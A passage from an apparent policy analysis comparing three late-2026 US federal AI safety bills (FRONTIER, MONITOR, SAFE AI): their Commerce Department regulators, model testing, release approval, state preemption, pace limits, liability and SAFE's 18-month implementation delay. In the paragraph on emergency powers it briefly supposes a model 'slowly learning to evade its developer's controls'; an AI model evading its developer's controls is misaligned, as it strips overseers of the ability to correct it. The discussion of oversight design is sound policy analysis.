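The three federal proposals of late 2026 all put a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they divide the other parts of the law differently and are at different stages. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a section-by-section summary of her revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The bipartisan sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce all three in the Congress that meets in January 2027.

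The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | The government may block dangerous models | Developers need approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block those that seem unacceptably dangerous |
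| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

**FRONTIER** leaves the most for later, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have had 180 days to write several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and a system for licensing verifiers. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay criticizes the bill for doing too little to set up the new office. The criticism is serious for a staged law, because a regulator that starts late or understaffed delays every later stage.

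The bill's treatment of state law changed the most. The June draft included a three-year suspension of state laws. After the advocacy group Public Knowledge and others objected, the sponsors limited preemption in the July bill to the catastrophic risks that the federal law covered. This left states free to legislate on matters such as privacy and child safety, and won over Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the July bill would still have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The revised version lets stronger state laws stand. Jay Obernolte, the bill's former Republican co-sponsor, is not a sponsor of the revised version, although Trahan has said they are still talking.

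MONITOR fixes the most at the start, because developers must get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as writing into law the administration's informal practice, under which OpenAI waited for permission to launch GPT-5.6 widely. A statute would at least give companies a procedure they could read and challenge. Under MONITOR, a slow or understaffed regulator holds models back, whereas a regulator with only a power to block would let them through. Requiring approval is safer if the danger is great, but it makes the regulator's errors more damaging and depends most heavily on tests that do not yet exist.

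Schiff had argued in September that Congress could not repeat its failure to regulate social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and wanted to require them at every company. SAFE comes closer to this than his own bill does, though SAFE's evaluators would work for the government.

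**SAFE AI** has the broadest scope of the three. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the bill covers dangers like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a laboratory. It is also the only one that deals directly with the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to state and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities or the inputs to development would grow. The Center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

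In Gan's model, a limit on speed works because it binds every company equally. If each company proposed its own limit under SAFE and officials accepted different ones, the companies would keep competing for the market. The regulator would have to set comparable limits, and capabilities are much harder to compare than spending on chips.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A victim might then not have to prove what a developer's staff knew, which is in dispute in the Hugging Face case. This liability could start early because it doesn't depend on safety tests. A court reviews an incident after it happens. Hashim and colleagues mention no such provision in FRONTIER or MONITOR.

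The bills also differ in how they define danger. SAFE's ordinary power to block covers models that seem "unacceptably dangerous", which leaves much to the Secretary's judgement. Its emergency power appears narrower. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says it targets models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording limits abuse, but it might not cover a model that is slowly learning to evade its developer's controls.

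Jacobs says that SAFE is "built to adapt as the technology changes". The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no expiry date or compulsory review in any of the three bills. An expiry date and a compulsory review would be most useful for SAFE's limits on pace, where officials have the least experience and a mistake would do the most harm.

### SAFE's 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

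The order is sensible in principle, because the power to prevent permanent harm comes first and the requirements that depend on new tests come later. Officials also need time to hire evaluators and write standards.

With the figures used earlier, going 18 months without the rule causes a loss of 0.5 × 0.05 × 400 × 1.5 = 15. If mistakes last three years, waiting saves only 9, so the delay is too long. But if emergency orders alone provide half of the law's protection, the loss from waiting falls to 7.5 and the delay is barely worthwhile. Whether SAFE's delay is reasonable therefore depends largely on how well the early orders would work.

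The powers to stop a dangerous model may not work that well, because the Secretary must first know about the model. If the embedded evaluators and incident reports are among the delayed measures, the Secretary will spend a year and a half with no reliable way to tell which model to halt. Officials would have to rely on voluntary tests, intelligence, news reports and whatever California and New York collect under their own laws. SAFE at least leaves those state laws in place, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have displaced them.

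Gan's racing companies also take eighteen months to get from automated engineering to superhuman science. If that period began the day SAFE became law, most of the law's duties would start only as the period ended. Three-quarters of the danger would have fallen in the three months before that. Nobody knows whether development will follow this path, but the example shows why starting nearly all the duties on one date is risky.

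Congress could keep the 18 months for safety standards and start other duties sooner. Companies already track incidents, and the leading ones have promised to hire outside auditors, so reporting and access for evaluators might take a few months to arrange. Until the standards were written, evaluators would have no official test to apply, but they could still tell the Secretary what they saw, and their experience would help officials write the standards.

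The date also matters politically. If Congress passed SAFE at the start of July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. The new administration would start its term having to enforce standards that the previous one wrote and that it might not want.
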